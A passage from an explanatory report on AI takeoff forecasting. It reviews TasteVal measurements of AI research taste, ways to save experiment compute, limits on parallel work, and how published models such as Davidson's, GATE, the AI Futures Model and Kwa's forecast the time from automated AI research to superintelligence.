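| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
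| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

In the standard set-up, only Opus 5.5 has an interval that lies entirely above the human baseline. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. But the baseline is demanding, because a model's average performance is compared with the best human attempt.

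Separating research from coding doesn't seem to distort the results much. When Opus 4.8 did both, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder.

### How fast is taste improving?

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) after that. The change is statistically clear, and removing the two newest models hardly alters the faster rate. But final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace.

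The two measures can diverge because scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off. Once an expert's progress has slowed, a slightly better score can take many more hours of compute, so a model that does slightly better can have a much larger compute multiplier. Opus 5.5 matched the experts' score with less than half the compute, but with the full budget it scored only 14% higher than they did.

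The choice of trend matters for the feedback loop. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, which matches *T* in the formula. Eth and Davidson's very rough estimate that AI systems were improving 64-fold a year implies a doubling every two months. If taste depends only on this overall improvement, a three-month doubling time for taste gives a τ of about 0.67, well above both thresholds in the running example (0.17 when extra labour still helps and 0.4 when only experiments limit progress). Five months, the upper end of the interval for the recent trend, gives 0.4, equal to the higher threshold. The older 14-month doubling time gives 0.14, just below the lower one.

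On these numbers, the case for acceleration depends on a trend with less than ten months of data. Eth and Davidson's measure of software also includes some of the value of better research ability, so counting taste separately may double-count part of that value.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into two existing forecasting models, and call the results naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Model, this raised the share of simulations in which better taste alone sustains an acceleration from 51% to 88%. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains itself if the return to researcher quality is above about 0.21. Their estimates of that return range from 0.15 to 0.3. This assumes AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to humans, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about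 30% of spending.

### What 40-hour tasks can show about frontier research

TasteVal gives good evidence that AI systems can match experts at improving a solution when the problem is clear and feedback is quick. Choosing which problem to work on is also part of research taste, and the benchmark doesn't test it.

It also gives researchers little reason to invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted. Most either tuned a known method or combined several, some changed a component, and none contained a new one. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts also found no inventions. But the humans didn't invent anything either: 20% of their solutions tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% changed a component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to improve results, so these findings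 can't show whether AI systems could invent something like the transformer.

Frontier research also lacks such clear scores. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the Researcher's access to the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the human experts could see their scores. Both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign here that models are improving more slowly on vaguer tasks.

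The difference in scale is harder to assess. The published example trains a model with 33.5 million parameters, whereas leading models are many thousands of times larger. TasteVal scores choices by how well they work at the size of the test, but frontier researchers need changes that still work in far larger models. A high multiplier on one H100 is therefore consistent with poor judgement about which changes will work at larger scale.

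Models also do too little to check whether gains are real, which would waste a lot of compute at larger scales. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best humans began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a gain.

The benchmark may understate AI systems' abilities for other reasons too. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt, and Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to improve the software around the models. Companies may not yet be training their models specifically to choose good experiments.

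### Ways to save experiment compute

Researchers don't need to run an experiment if they can predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models had closed about half the gap in accuracy between assuming that the last score would repeat and making the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

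Longer thinking also seems to help. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. In another version, the model had to keep thinking until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It predicted results and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment. This version was 1.38 times as efficient with compute as the usual one, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. It also cost 53% more.

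This thinking uses chips too, so a company has to spend some compute to get a higher compute multiplier. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which about $100 was for the 40 hours on the H100. Nearly two thirds therefore went on running AI systems, though their price includes the developer's profit. The share would be much lower if each experiment used thousands of chips, because the same amount of thinking could guide a far larger experiment.

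Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives more detail on the March 2024 survey in which five AI company researchers imagined having 30 faster copies of every colleague. The scenario does not include the trade-off a company with fixed compute would face, because compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate and the AI workers had extra chips of their own.

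Most of the five thought that the time it takes to run experiments would be the main bottleneck. They disagreed widely about how much it could help to use compute better.

| Change | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | 1.3× | 1.5–2× | 2–5× | 2–5× | 1.05× |
| Better experiment design | 1.15× | less than removing bugs | 2–4× | 2–5× | 1.1–1.15× |
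| Smaller trials where possible | 1.05× | more than removing bugs | 10× | "massively speeds things up" | 1.15–1.2× |
| Better use of staff and chips | 1.2× | about the same as removing bugs | 10–100× | very little | 1.05× |
| Whole scenario: overall pace of progress | 1.5–3× | 3.3× | 20× | 2.5–10× | 3–10× |

The estimates for bugs, design and smaller trials cover only the experimental part of a project, and the savings overlap. If better planning stops a team from running a pointless experiment, fixing that experiment's bugs saves nothing more. Researcher 3's four estimates multiply to between 400 and 20,000, but Researcher 3 expected progress to be only 20 times as fast. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their own guesses for each kind of saving, they got a 417-fold speed-up for a superhuman AI researcher. They decided this was too high and settled on 25-fold.

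Small experiments use little compute, and the time needed to code them often limits how many a company can run. AI coders could remove that limit. But some ideas that work in large models fail in small ones. One interviewee pointed out that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. AI researchers might save compute by working out the smallest model on which each idea is worth testing.

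**Early stopping.** Suppose seven out of ten trials fail, and the failure is clear a fifth of the way through. Stopping them then saves 56% of the compute, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many trials. The saving is smaller if some good ideas start slowly and researchers have to let doubtful trials continue. Models don't seem to do this well yet. In TasteVal, humans cancelled about five experiments in each of their best attempts, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5 and 0.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

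**Catching bugs before a run.** AI coders could check every experiment before it starts and monitor it while it runs. The gain is limited by how much compute bugs now waste. If they ruin 30% of experiment compute, removing them all would give 43% more useful experiments. Companies already test most large runs at a smaller size first, so the interviewees expected bugs to waste little compute at large scale. The gain could be larger if "bugs" includes experiments that work as intended but answer a misguided question.

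**Testing several variables at once.** Suppose researchers want to test three changes to a training method, comparing four runs with each change to four without it. Testing each change separately against the same four ordinary runs takes 16 runs. Testing all eight combinations of the changes takes only eight runs, because every run provides evidence about all three changes. This works best if the changes don't strongly affect one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that more elaborate experiments of this kind would speed up research by 1.1 to 1.5 times. In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 often combined several training runs in one experiment, while the humans usually made a single change.

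The interviewees suggested research that needs less compute, such as improving prompts, the software around a model and specialised fine-tuning, which are limited more by skilled labour than by compute. One proposed using AI workers' best output as training data for the next model, although producing that output also takes compute. How far a company could get this way depends on whether such improvements can keep adding abilities while the underlying model hardly changes.

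### From the best human to far-superhuman taste

Most of these savings run out once a company wastes little compute. Choosing experiments better might allow larger gains, because their value varies a lot. One interviewee expected this value to follow a power law, with a few experiments worth far more than the rest. Another thought that skill at choosing experiments has an upper limit, because results are noisy and many humans already choose well.

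Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate the potential gain from differences between human researchers. From November 2024 to March 2025, they asked friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research at their company would go if everyone were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. For experiment choice alone, the median was 3.25 times.

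Eight friends' guesses about an imaginary company are weak evidence, and Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate well beyond them. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the median and the best. They therefore square 3.25, their factor for one gap, round the result to ten and raise their progress multiplier from 25 to 250. The same method would give 100 if the factor were 2, and 625 if it were 5.

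They also believe that the best possible AI could outperform the best humans at least 1,000-fold just by choosing better experiments. That is almost six steps, each as large as the gap between a median and a top researcher, if each step multiplies progress by 3.25. If one experiment in 20 now leads to an improvement, choosing only the successful ones would produce 20 times as many improvements with the same compute. The remaining 50-fold gain would have to come from finding much more valuable ideas to test, and we can't tell from a survey of human differences whether such ideas exist.

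Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that today's best researchers are unlikely to be at the limit of what is possible. They speculate that among the people of 1,000 or a million Earths, someone would have about ten times the taste of the best researcher alive. If the logarithm of taste followed a bell curve, the gain would probably be smaller. The most extreme person would be only about one standard deviation further from the average in a population 1,000 times as large, and about two in a population a million times as large. If the 3.25-fold gap within a company covers three standard deviations, the best person would have about 1.5 times the taste of today's best researcher in the first case and about twice in the second. A tenfold gain would require taste to vary much more across the whole population, or extreme ability to be more common than a bell curve would give.

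TasteVal supports the more modest claim that AI can exceed strong human researchers, but its multiplier of 2.3 on short tasks is far below tenfold or 1,000-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their reasoning highly speculative and have since published a newer model.

### Experiments that have to wait for one another

Good taste often means using one result to choose the next experiment, which takes time. Suppose researchers want to find the highest learning rate (a setting that controls how much a model changes at each training step) at which training stays stable, and have 1,023 possible values to test. If they test the middle value, then the middle of the remaining range, and so on, they need only ten experiments, but must run them one after another. If they use two rounds, running all the experiments in each round at the same time, they need 62. To get the answer in one round, they need all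 1,023.

A company can therefore save time by using much more compute. If its compute is fixed, it may need more rounds of trials. Ten rounds of two-week trials take 20 weeks however fast the researchers think. To an AI researcher that thinks 50 times as fast as a human, each two-week trial would feel like almost two years.

TasteVal measures progress through this kind of sequence. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, not reaching it in the original time with half the chips. Better taste can thus reduce the number of rounds a project needs, but it can't make a necessary trial run faster, whereas smaller trials and faster chips can. The time spent on trials also adds to what Ord calls generation time, since better AI researchers can't exist until someone has found and tested the improvements.

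### Limits on working in parallel

The growth equation already accounts for duplicated work because α is below 1. With α = 0.3, 30 times as many researchers would produce a 2.8-fold gain, close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's threefold figure. Forethought's takeoff model also includes a parameter for duplicated work.

But as Ho and Whitfill objected, this penalty doesn't limit how much work can happen at once. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, makes the same objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) and proposes a way to model such a limit. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

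He therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is software that manages a team of AI agents. A company can't use more research input at once than these tools allow, so whichever of the two is scarcer limits progress.

In the notation of the growth equation, suppose that this limit rises in proportion to *A*<sup>κ</sup>. Suppose also that α is greater than β, so the loop would speed up without the limit. Three outcomes are then possible:

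- If κ is at least α, the limit never holds progress back for long, and the usual result stands.
- If κ lies between β and α, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If κ equals β, progress settles into steady exponential growth. It may be faster than before automation, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

A historical estimate of *r* can't distinguish between these outcomes, because it covers a period when, in Trammell's view, a lack of researchers usually mattered more than the difficulty of combining their work. With a thousand times as many researchers, the difficulty of combining their work could matter more.

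One reply is that AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than humans. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell agrees that this could produce a large one-time gain, but says it would raise the limit without removing it. Further gains might come from better shared memory, though even perfect coordination wouldn't shorten a training run.

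Another reply is that the argument applies mainly to adding more researchers. Trammell accepts that progress could also speed up if each AI system develops better taste, or if companies make their AI researchers more varied than a human team. At present, copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may overlook the same promising experiment. Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, and presents his argument as a reason to doubt existing forecasts of whether and when it will happen.

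Nobody has measured κ for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. Researchers could see how many agents can work on it before they start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination software raises that number. Fixing the time separates the limits of parallel work from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as research goes on.

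## How do published takeoff models divide compute, and what speeds do they forecast?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing part of human work to far exceeding the best humans. To forecast how long it will last, modellers have to combine returns to research, substitution, taste and the supply of compute. They divide the compute between AI researchers and experiments in very different ways.

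The main earlier models are Tom Davidson's from 2023, described in his *Takeoff speeds report*, and Epoch AI's *GATE*. The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and updated its forecasts in April and August 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, presents a much simpler version built by Thomas Kwa. Eli Lifland, who co-authored the AI Futures Model, had earlier outlined a simulation of individual experiments in *Pseudocode for the model*.

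| Model | Uses of compute | How the shares are set | How labour and experiments combine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Training, AI researchers, experiments | Assumed spending paths | Many research tasks, which AI gradually takes over, plus experiments | 50% chance of less than 3 years from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them |
| GATE | Training and running AI | A planner chooses them | No distinction: software improves with total research spending | Economic growth of roughly 6–60% a year for about a decade |
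| AI Futures Model | Training, AI coders, experiments | Fixed percentages | σ of about 0.87, with the result multiplied by taste | 43% chance of less than 3 years from automated coder to superintelligence |
| Kwa's model | A single total | No division | σ of 1 | 99% of AI research automated in 2032; no later takeoff |
| Lifland's simulation | Experiments | At most three running per team | Each experiment goes through separate stages | No forecast |

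The models measure speed differently. Davidson's model measures takeoff from when AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, while the AI Futures Model measures it from when AI can replace a company's coders. GATE measures economic growth, which may lag well behind what AI can do.

### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson's median estimate is that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10<sup>36</sup> calculations with 2020 methods. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of the tasks, weighted by how much people earned from them in 2020, would need 10,000 times less. In his model, as effective compute rises between these two levels, AI takes over more of the research on software and hardware, which raises effective compute further.

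Davidson distinguishes between AI that can do a task and AI that could automate it. If AI can do half of all tasks but the available chips can run only one copy, it can't replace the people who do those tasks. The compute for running AI therefore limits automation even after AI has been trained to do the tasks.

His forecast depends heavily on the starting assumption. With the median of 10<sup>36</sup>, he gives a 25% chance that AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in less than a year, and a 50% chance that it takes less than three years. With a median of 10<sup>31</sup>, the chances rise to 40% and 70%. He calls all these probabilities far from robust.

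Davidson's probability of a takeoff in less than three years falls from 50% to 30% if takeoff is measured from AI that can do 20% of AI research to AI that can do all of it, instead of by the economy's tasks. He expects AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research should already be well under way by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks.

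With Davidson's original settings, the model forecast that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move this date up to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow within a year, but the AI Futures Project notes that neither he nor Epoch AI claims to model the period after full automation well.

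The companies in Davidson's model don't choose their spending to maximise profit, which he considers a significant weakness. The model can show what happens if spending follows a certain path, but not which path a company would prefer.

GATE's planner divides compute between training and running AI, and also decides how much to invest in chips, research and everything else. In one of *GATE*'s examples, a model trained with 10<sup>30</sup> calculations becomes as capable as one trained with 10<sup>31</sup> when it is run with 100 times as much compute. The planner uses the extra compute only on tasks where it is worthwhile.

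Software research has a much simpler place in GATE:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*<sup>−β</sup> × (spending on software research)<sup>λ</sup>

In GATE, the exponent λ represents the returns to extra spending. A dollar has the same effect whether it pays a human, runs an AI researcher or funds an experiment. GATE therefore optimises one division of compute but does not model *s*, the share of research compute that runs AI researchers.

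The main result in Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* is that economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year while AI automates the economy. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE with median settings forecasts AI that can do almost everything a person can in 2034.

Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, noted that it leaves out the share of compute that goes to AI research experiments. He thought companies were using more compute for research than for training or useful inference, so GATE may omit the largest use. He also thought its assumptions effectively ignored AI that was faster or better than humans. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, but GATE's software equation confirms his point about experiments.

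### How the AI Futures Model turns compute into progress

The AI Futures Model simulates a single leading company that gives fixed percentages of its compute to training, AI coders and experiments. The company's total compute grows along an assumed path, so the compute for each use grows too.

The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. By default, the curve levels off at 105%. The extra 5% has no physical meaning, but it ensures that AI eventually does all the coding rather than only approaching 100%. AI also becomes more efficient at the tasks it has already taken over.

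The model does optimise how human coders and AI coding compute are divided among tasks, choosing the division that produces the most coding. As in Tadepalli's model, the tasks substitute poorly for each other, with a ρ of −2, or a σ of one third. If AI could do half of the tasks using almost no compute, effective coding labour would be 2.8 times as high as before. If it could do 90% of them, effective coding labour would be about 32 times as high.

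To allow for diminishing returns to working in parallel, the model takes roughly the square root of coding labour. It then combines the result with experiment compute:

experiment throughput = [(1 − θ) × (coding labour<sup>0.5</sup>)<sup>ρ</sup> + θ × (experiment compute<sup>0.65</sup>)<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The median value of ρ is −0.155, so even unlimited coding labour would produce only a finite speed-up. The authors are very unsure how large it would be, and their 90% range runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

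The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 20-fold. With the median ρ, this implies a θ of about 0.63, close to the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill use. A tenfold cut in experiment compute would then reduce the pace to about 37% of its original level, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in their earlier forecast.

These values also suggest that automating all coding would have a modest effect on its own. In the model's median case, effective coding labour is 32 times its human-only level when the automated coder arrives. With the illustrative θ of 0.63, this increase raises experiment throughput only 1.8-fold.

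Taste multiplies throughput and can add much more. The original settings give the median researcher a taste of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand researcher a taste of 3.7. AI taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations of human skill each time effective compute grows by a given factor. A superintelligent AI researcher is three times as far above the median as the best human, so its taste would be about 50 times the median researcher's (3.7<sup>3</sup>).

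A survey with 12 responses roughly fits this pattern within the human range, but there are no data beyond that range. The model also puts an upper limit on taste, though the limit makes little difference near the human range.

In the model, AI replaces only the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The company's taste is the average across its researchers, so the first replacements have little effect. Kwa doubts that the model should use an average, because the best researchers can set research directions for everyone else. If Kwa is right, the model understates how much the best researchers contribute now.

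Research input is throughput multiplied by taste, and it enters the usual growth equation for software efficiency (*A*). The new level of effective compute then determines how well AI can code and choose experiments in the next step.

### When better taste is enough by itself

In what the paper calls a taste-only singularity, progress would keep accelerating after full automation even if only taste improved, with no additional compute or coding labour. If taste grows in proportion to *A*<sup>τ</sup>, this requires τ to be greater than β, the same condition as when only experiments limit progress.

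In the AI Futures Project's median case, τ is about 0.25, so taste doubles with every four doublings of *A*. With β at about 0.32, the research input needed for a given percentage gain in *A* rises about 2.4-fold over those four doublings. Better taste makes each experiment worth only twice as much, so the next doubling of taste takes about 1.2 times as long as the last (2.4/2).

In general, the ratio between one doubling time and the previous one is:

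ratio = 2<sup>β/τ − 1</sup>

A ratio below 1 means that progress accelerates, which happened in 38% of the December 2025 simulations. In 17%, each doubling took at most about 70% as long as the one before; 70% was typical in the forecast for *AI 2027*.

A ratio above 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because the full model also includes growing compute and better AI coders. Many simulations without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence quickly. In others, the acceleration fades and the company has to wait for more compute.

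*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave new values for taste. Lifland raised his after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. The table shows what the new values imply if β and all the other parameters stay at the December medians.

| Settings | Speed of taste improvement (the model's slope parameter) | Taste of a top researcher (median = 1) | Implied τ | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
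|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

So the three authors fall on both sides of the threshold, although their estimates of taste are fairly similar. Small changes can also move many simulations across it, which may be why Jaffe and Sherburn's baseline for a taste-only singularity was 51% rather than 38%.

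### Model forecasts and the authors' own views

The authors treat the model's output as one source of evidence and adjust for what the model leaves out. The next table gives the December 2025 results with Lifland's settings.

| | Model output | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of the automated coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 1 year of the automated coder | 26% | 30% |
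| Chance of superintelligence within 3 years of the automated coder | 43% | 60% |
| Median time from automated coder to superintelligence | about 5 years | about 2 years |

Lifland moved the forecast date of the automated coder later, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and training data might run short. He forecast a faster takeoff, mainly because AI could also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A company with abundant AI labour could also switch to research that needs less experiment compute, whereas the model assumes a fixed relationship between labour and compute.

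These adjustments are judgements, and the largest has a large effect. The adjustments add 17 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in less than three years, but only four to the chance of one in less than a year. Hardware takes time to build, so most of the extra probability comes from cases where software progress alone is too slow.

Kokotajlo made similar adjustments, and his median forecast was about a year and a half from automated coder to superintelligence. He didn't trust the model much for the date of the automated coder, and trusted it even less for takeoff. He also expected disagreements about how to model takeoff to matter more than new evidence about any parameter. Among other things, he wanted to examine the time needed for steps that have to happen in order, since the model treats experiment compute as the main bottleneck.

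The AI Futures Project revised these dates within months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier. Most of these changes came from faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo also adjusted his settings for a slightly faster takeoff.

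The August update corrected a more basic problem, which was that the takeoff model let a company benefit from better training methods without waiting to train a new AI model. The takeoff model now simulates the leading company's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The 26% chance of a takeoff in less than a year predates this correction, so it was probably too high for the settings used. The later increases in the taste parameters make takeoff faster and very fast takeoffs more likely.

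Halstead's August forecast depends heavily on adjustments for things outside the model. To allow for automated chip production, he capped the time from automated coder to expert-level AI in each simulation. The cap was equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or no cap at all. At least half of his simulated takeoffs therefore last no more than five years, regardless of the software loop. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unforeseen delays. The authors' forecasts now all assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude delays caused by government policy.

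### What moves the results most

The time from automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. Several other parameters can also lengthen it to more than six and a half years, including how much better the best researchers are than the median, how good the first automated coder's taste is, how fast software was improving in 2024, how much research slows down with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how much it speeds up with unlimited coding labour.

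Takeoff also tends to be faster in simulations where the automated coder arrives early. Among those that reach a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, in 2027, 35% have doubling times that shrink faster than in the *AI 2027* forecast, compared with 17% of all simulations. This is partly because the authors assume that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure the pattern is right, because if the automated coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more compute, which could make takeoff very fast.

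The division of compute doesn't appear among the most important parameters. A co-author explained in an online discussion that the team left out optimal allocation because it lacked time and expected other things to affect the results more. Optimising would also have made the equations harder to solve, and the co-author wasn't sure what "optimal" should mean when a company has to trade off research now against training later.

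The same author proposed checking how many extra experiment chips would make up for losing one chip that runs AI coders. That number is one when compute is divided optimally, but the author bet that it isn't one in the model.

A rough estimate of the effect uses the illustrative θ of 0.63 and assumes that AI does all the coding and at first supplies as much labour as the human coders did. Under the one-chip test, the best share for AI coders is then 31% of the compute that coders and experiments use together, falling to 22% once each chip supplies 1,000 times as much labour. A company that kept the share at 5% would lose about 20% of the attainable pace at first and 11% later. That would delay superintelligence, but whether the loop accelerates or fades would affect the timing much more.

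### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and depended less on METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. According to METR's note, changing the one for whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since reduced its reliance on time horizons, and in its August forecasts it gave most weight to how much AI speeds up coding.

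Kwa's model has eight parameters and a single equation for software progress:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × [human labour/(1 − *f*)]<sup>α</sup> × compute<sup>ζ</sup>

Here *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. AI does them so quickly that they never delay the research, and humans concentrate on the rest. Human labour therefore counts double when *f* is 50% and 100-fold when *f* is 99%. The share rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%.

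This equation does not include *s*. The same total compute counts as research compute however many AI researchers the company runs, so AI labour never takes chips away from experiments. This assumption is reasonable if humans are always the scarce labour, because the company then needs only enough AI labour to keep up with them, but it would poorly describe a company whose researchers are all AI systems.

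Kwa draws each parameter from a range of educated guesses. Kwa assumes that, at the start of 2026, AI can do 25–50% of research tasks and software efficiency is growing fivefold a year. β lies between 0.3 and 1. In the model, human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

In the median simulation, AI reaches 99% automation of AI research in the second half of 2032 according to the note's introduction, or in the middle of that year according to its list of findings. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date. By 2035, most simulations have at least a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency and a 300- to 3,000-fold gain in research output. Kwa considers several of his assumptions conservative, particularly that AI never automates everything and that tasks can't substitute for one another.

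The labour share, α/(α + ζ), ranges from 0.12 to 0.35. If AI supplied all the labour, this ratio would also be the best value of *s*. Kwa found that this variation had little effect on the date.

For example, suppose that by the time AI does 99% of the tasks, labour has grown 600-fold, counting both new staff and automation, and compute has grown 200-fold. Suppose also that α + ζ is 0.9.

| Labour share | Gain in research input when compute grows 200-fold | Gain in research input when compute is fixed |
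|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 130-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.35 | 170-fold | 7.5-fold |

The relative weights of labour and compute matter a great deal when only labour grows, but hardly at all when both grow by similar factors. Kwa's result therefore applies to the next several years of rapid chip purchases, but provides little evidence about a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

Lifland told Kwa that a σ of 1 was implausible because it would let infinite compute produce infinite progress with a fixed staff. Kwa replied that he doesn't think his choice of σ matters much, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period he models. He accepts that a σ of 1 leads to somewhat earlier dates.

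The date depends more on β and on how quickly better software leads to more automation. Within Kwa's range, raising automation from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold gain in efficiency. Even a β of 0.9 moves the date only to 2034, and a date after 2036 requires both a high β and slow automation. Kwa can't usefully test the model on earlier years, because AI did very little research before 2025.

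The model doesn't cover the later takeoff, from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. It doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, and without full automation, humans always limit the pace. Kwa notes that if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient, progress could be faster than in his model.

### Lifland's simulation of individual experiments

All the models described so far treat experiments as a continuous quantity. Lifland's earlier simulation instead starts with a pool of 10,000 separate experiments. Each has its own effect on software efficiency and its own times for designing the experiment, designing the software, programming, running the experiment and analysing the results. Ten research teams, which represent the whole company, choose experiments from the pool.

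A team can prepare a new experiment whenever fewer than three of its experiments are running. When an experiment finishes, the team analyses it and the company's software improves. Better software speeds up every stage of the work except the run itself, according to a schedule Lifland set by hand. Better monitoring can also shorten the runs.

This model includes the time spent waiting for experiments, which the other models' equations leave out. Suppose every experiment takes four weeks to prepare, four to run and one to analyse. A human team can prepare one experiment while another runs, so it gets a result every five weeks. If the team thinks and codes ten times as fast, preparation and analysis take half a week in total, but each run still takes four weeks. With three experiments running at once, the team gets a result about every week and a half, 3.3 times as often as before.

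Infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 3.75 times, because three experiments that each run for four weeks can't give more than three results every four weeks. If monitoring halved the average length of a run, the limit would double to 7.5 times. An aggregate formula can give a similar limit, but it can't show whether the cause is slow runs, a shortage of chips or too little time to prepare.

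In the simulation, a team with a taste of *T* draws *T* experiments at random and runs the one that offers the largest gain per unit of time the team must spend on it. How much taste helps depends on the pool of experiments. If one experiment in 20 succeeds and all successes are equally valuable, a taste of 2 almost doubles the success rate, a taste of 20 raises it about 13-fold, and no amount of taste can raise it more than 20-fold. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, doubling taste doubles research input until taste nears its assumed limit.

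*Pseudocode for the model* is an unfinished outline, and Lifland fitted its constants so that progress without automation looked roughly right. All teams have the same taste, and the limit of three experiments is fixed, though Lifland thought it should probably rise over time. Each experiment has a value labelled *C*, presumably its compute, but none of the steps uses it, so a team can run three huge experiments as easily as three small ones. Its AI researchers use no chips. To compare different values of *s*, the simulation would have to count the chips used by each experiment and AI researcher, and draw them from one total.

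## How many research-years separate automated research from superintelligence, and how long would they take?

The AI Futures Model calculates progress step by step from labour, taste and compute. A simpler way to forecast takeoff is to guess how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, and then guess how many times faster AI would make the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland used this method for *AI 2027* in April 2025 but replaced it with the AI Futures Model that December, so the numbers in *AI 2027* are no longer their current forecast. The older method is still useful to study because it has few steps, so it is easy to see how each guess affects the date.

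### A gap of 118 research-years

The forecast began with a superhuman coder, an earlier version of the automated coder milestone, in March 2027. This system could use 5% of the company's compute to run 30 times as many coding agents as the company had researchers, each 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the distance to the later milestones in human-only research-years, assuming no new staff and no training run larger than the one that produced the coder.

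| Step | Human-only research-years: median (80% interval) | Progress multiplier at the start | Progress multiplier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5–10), plus a 15% chance of zero | 5 | 25 |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3–380) | 25 | 250 |
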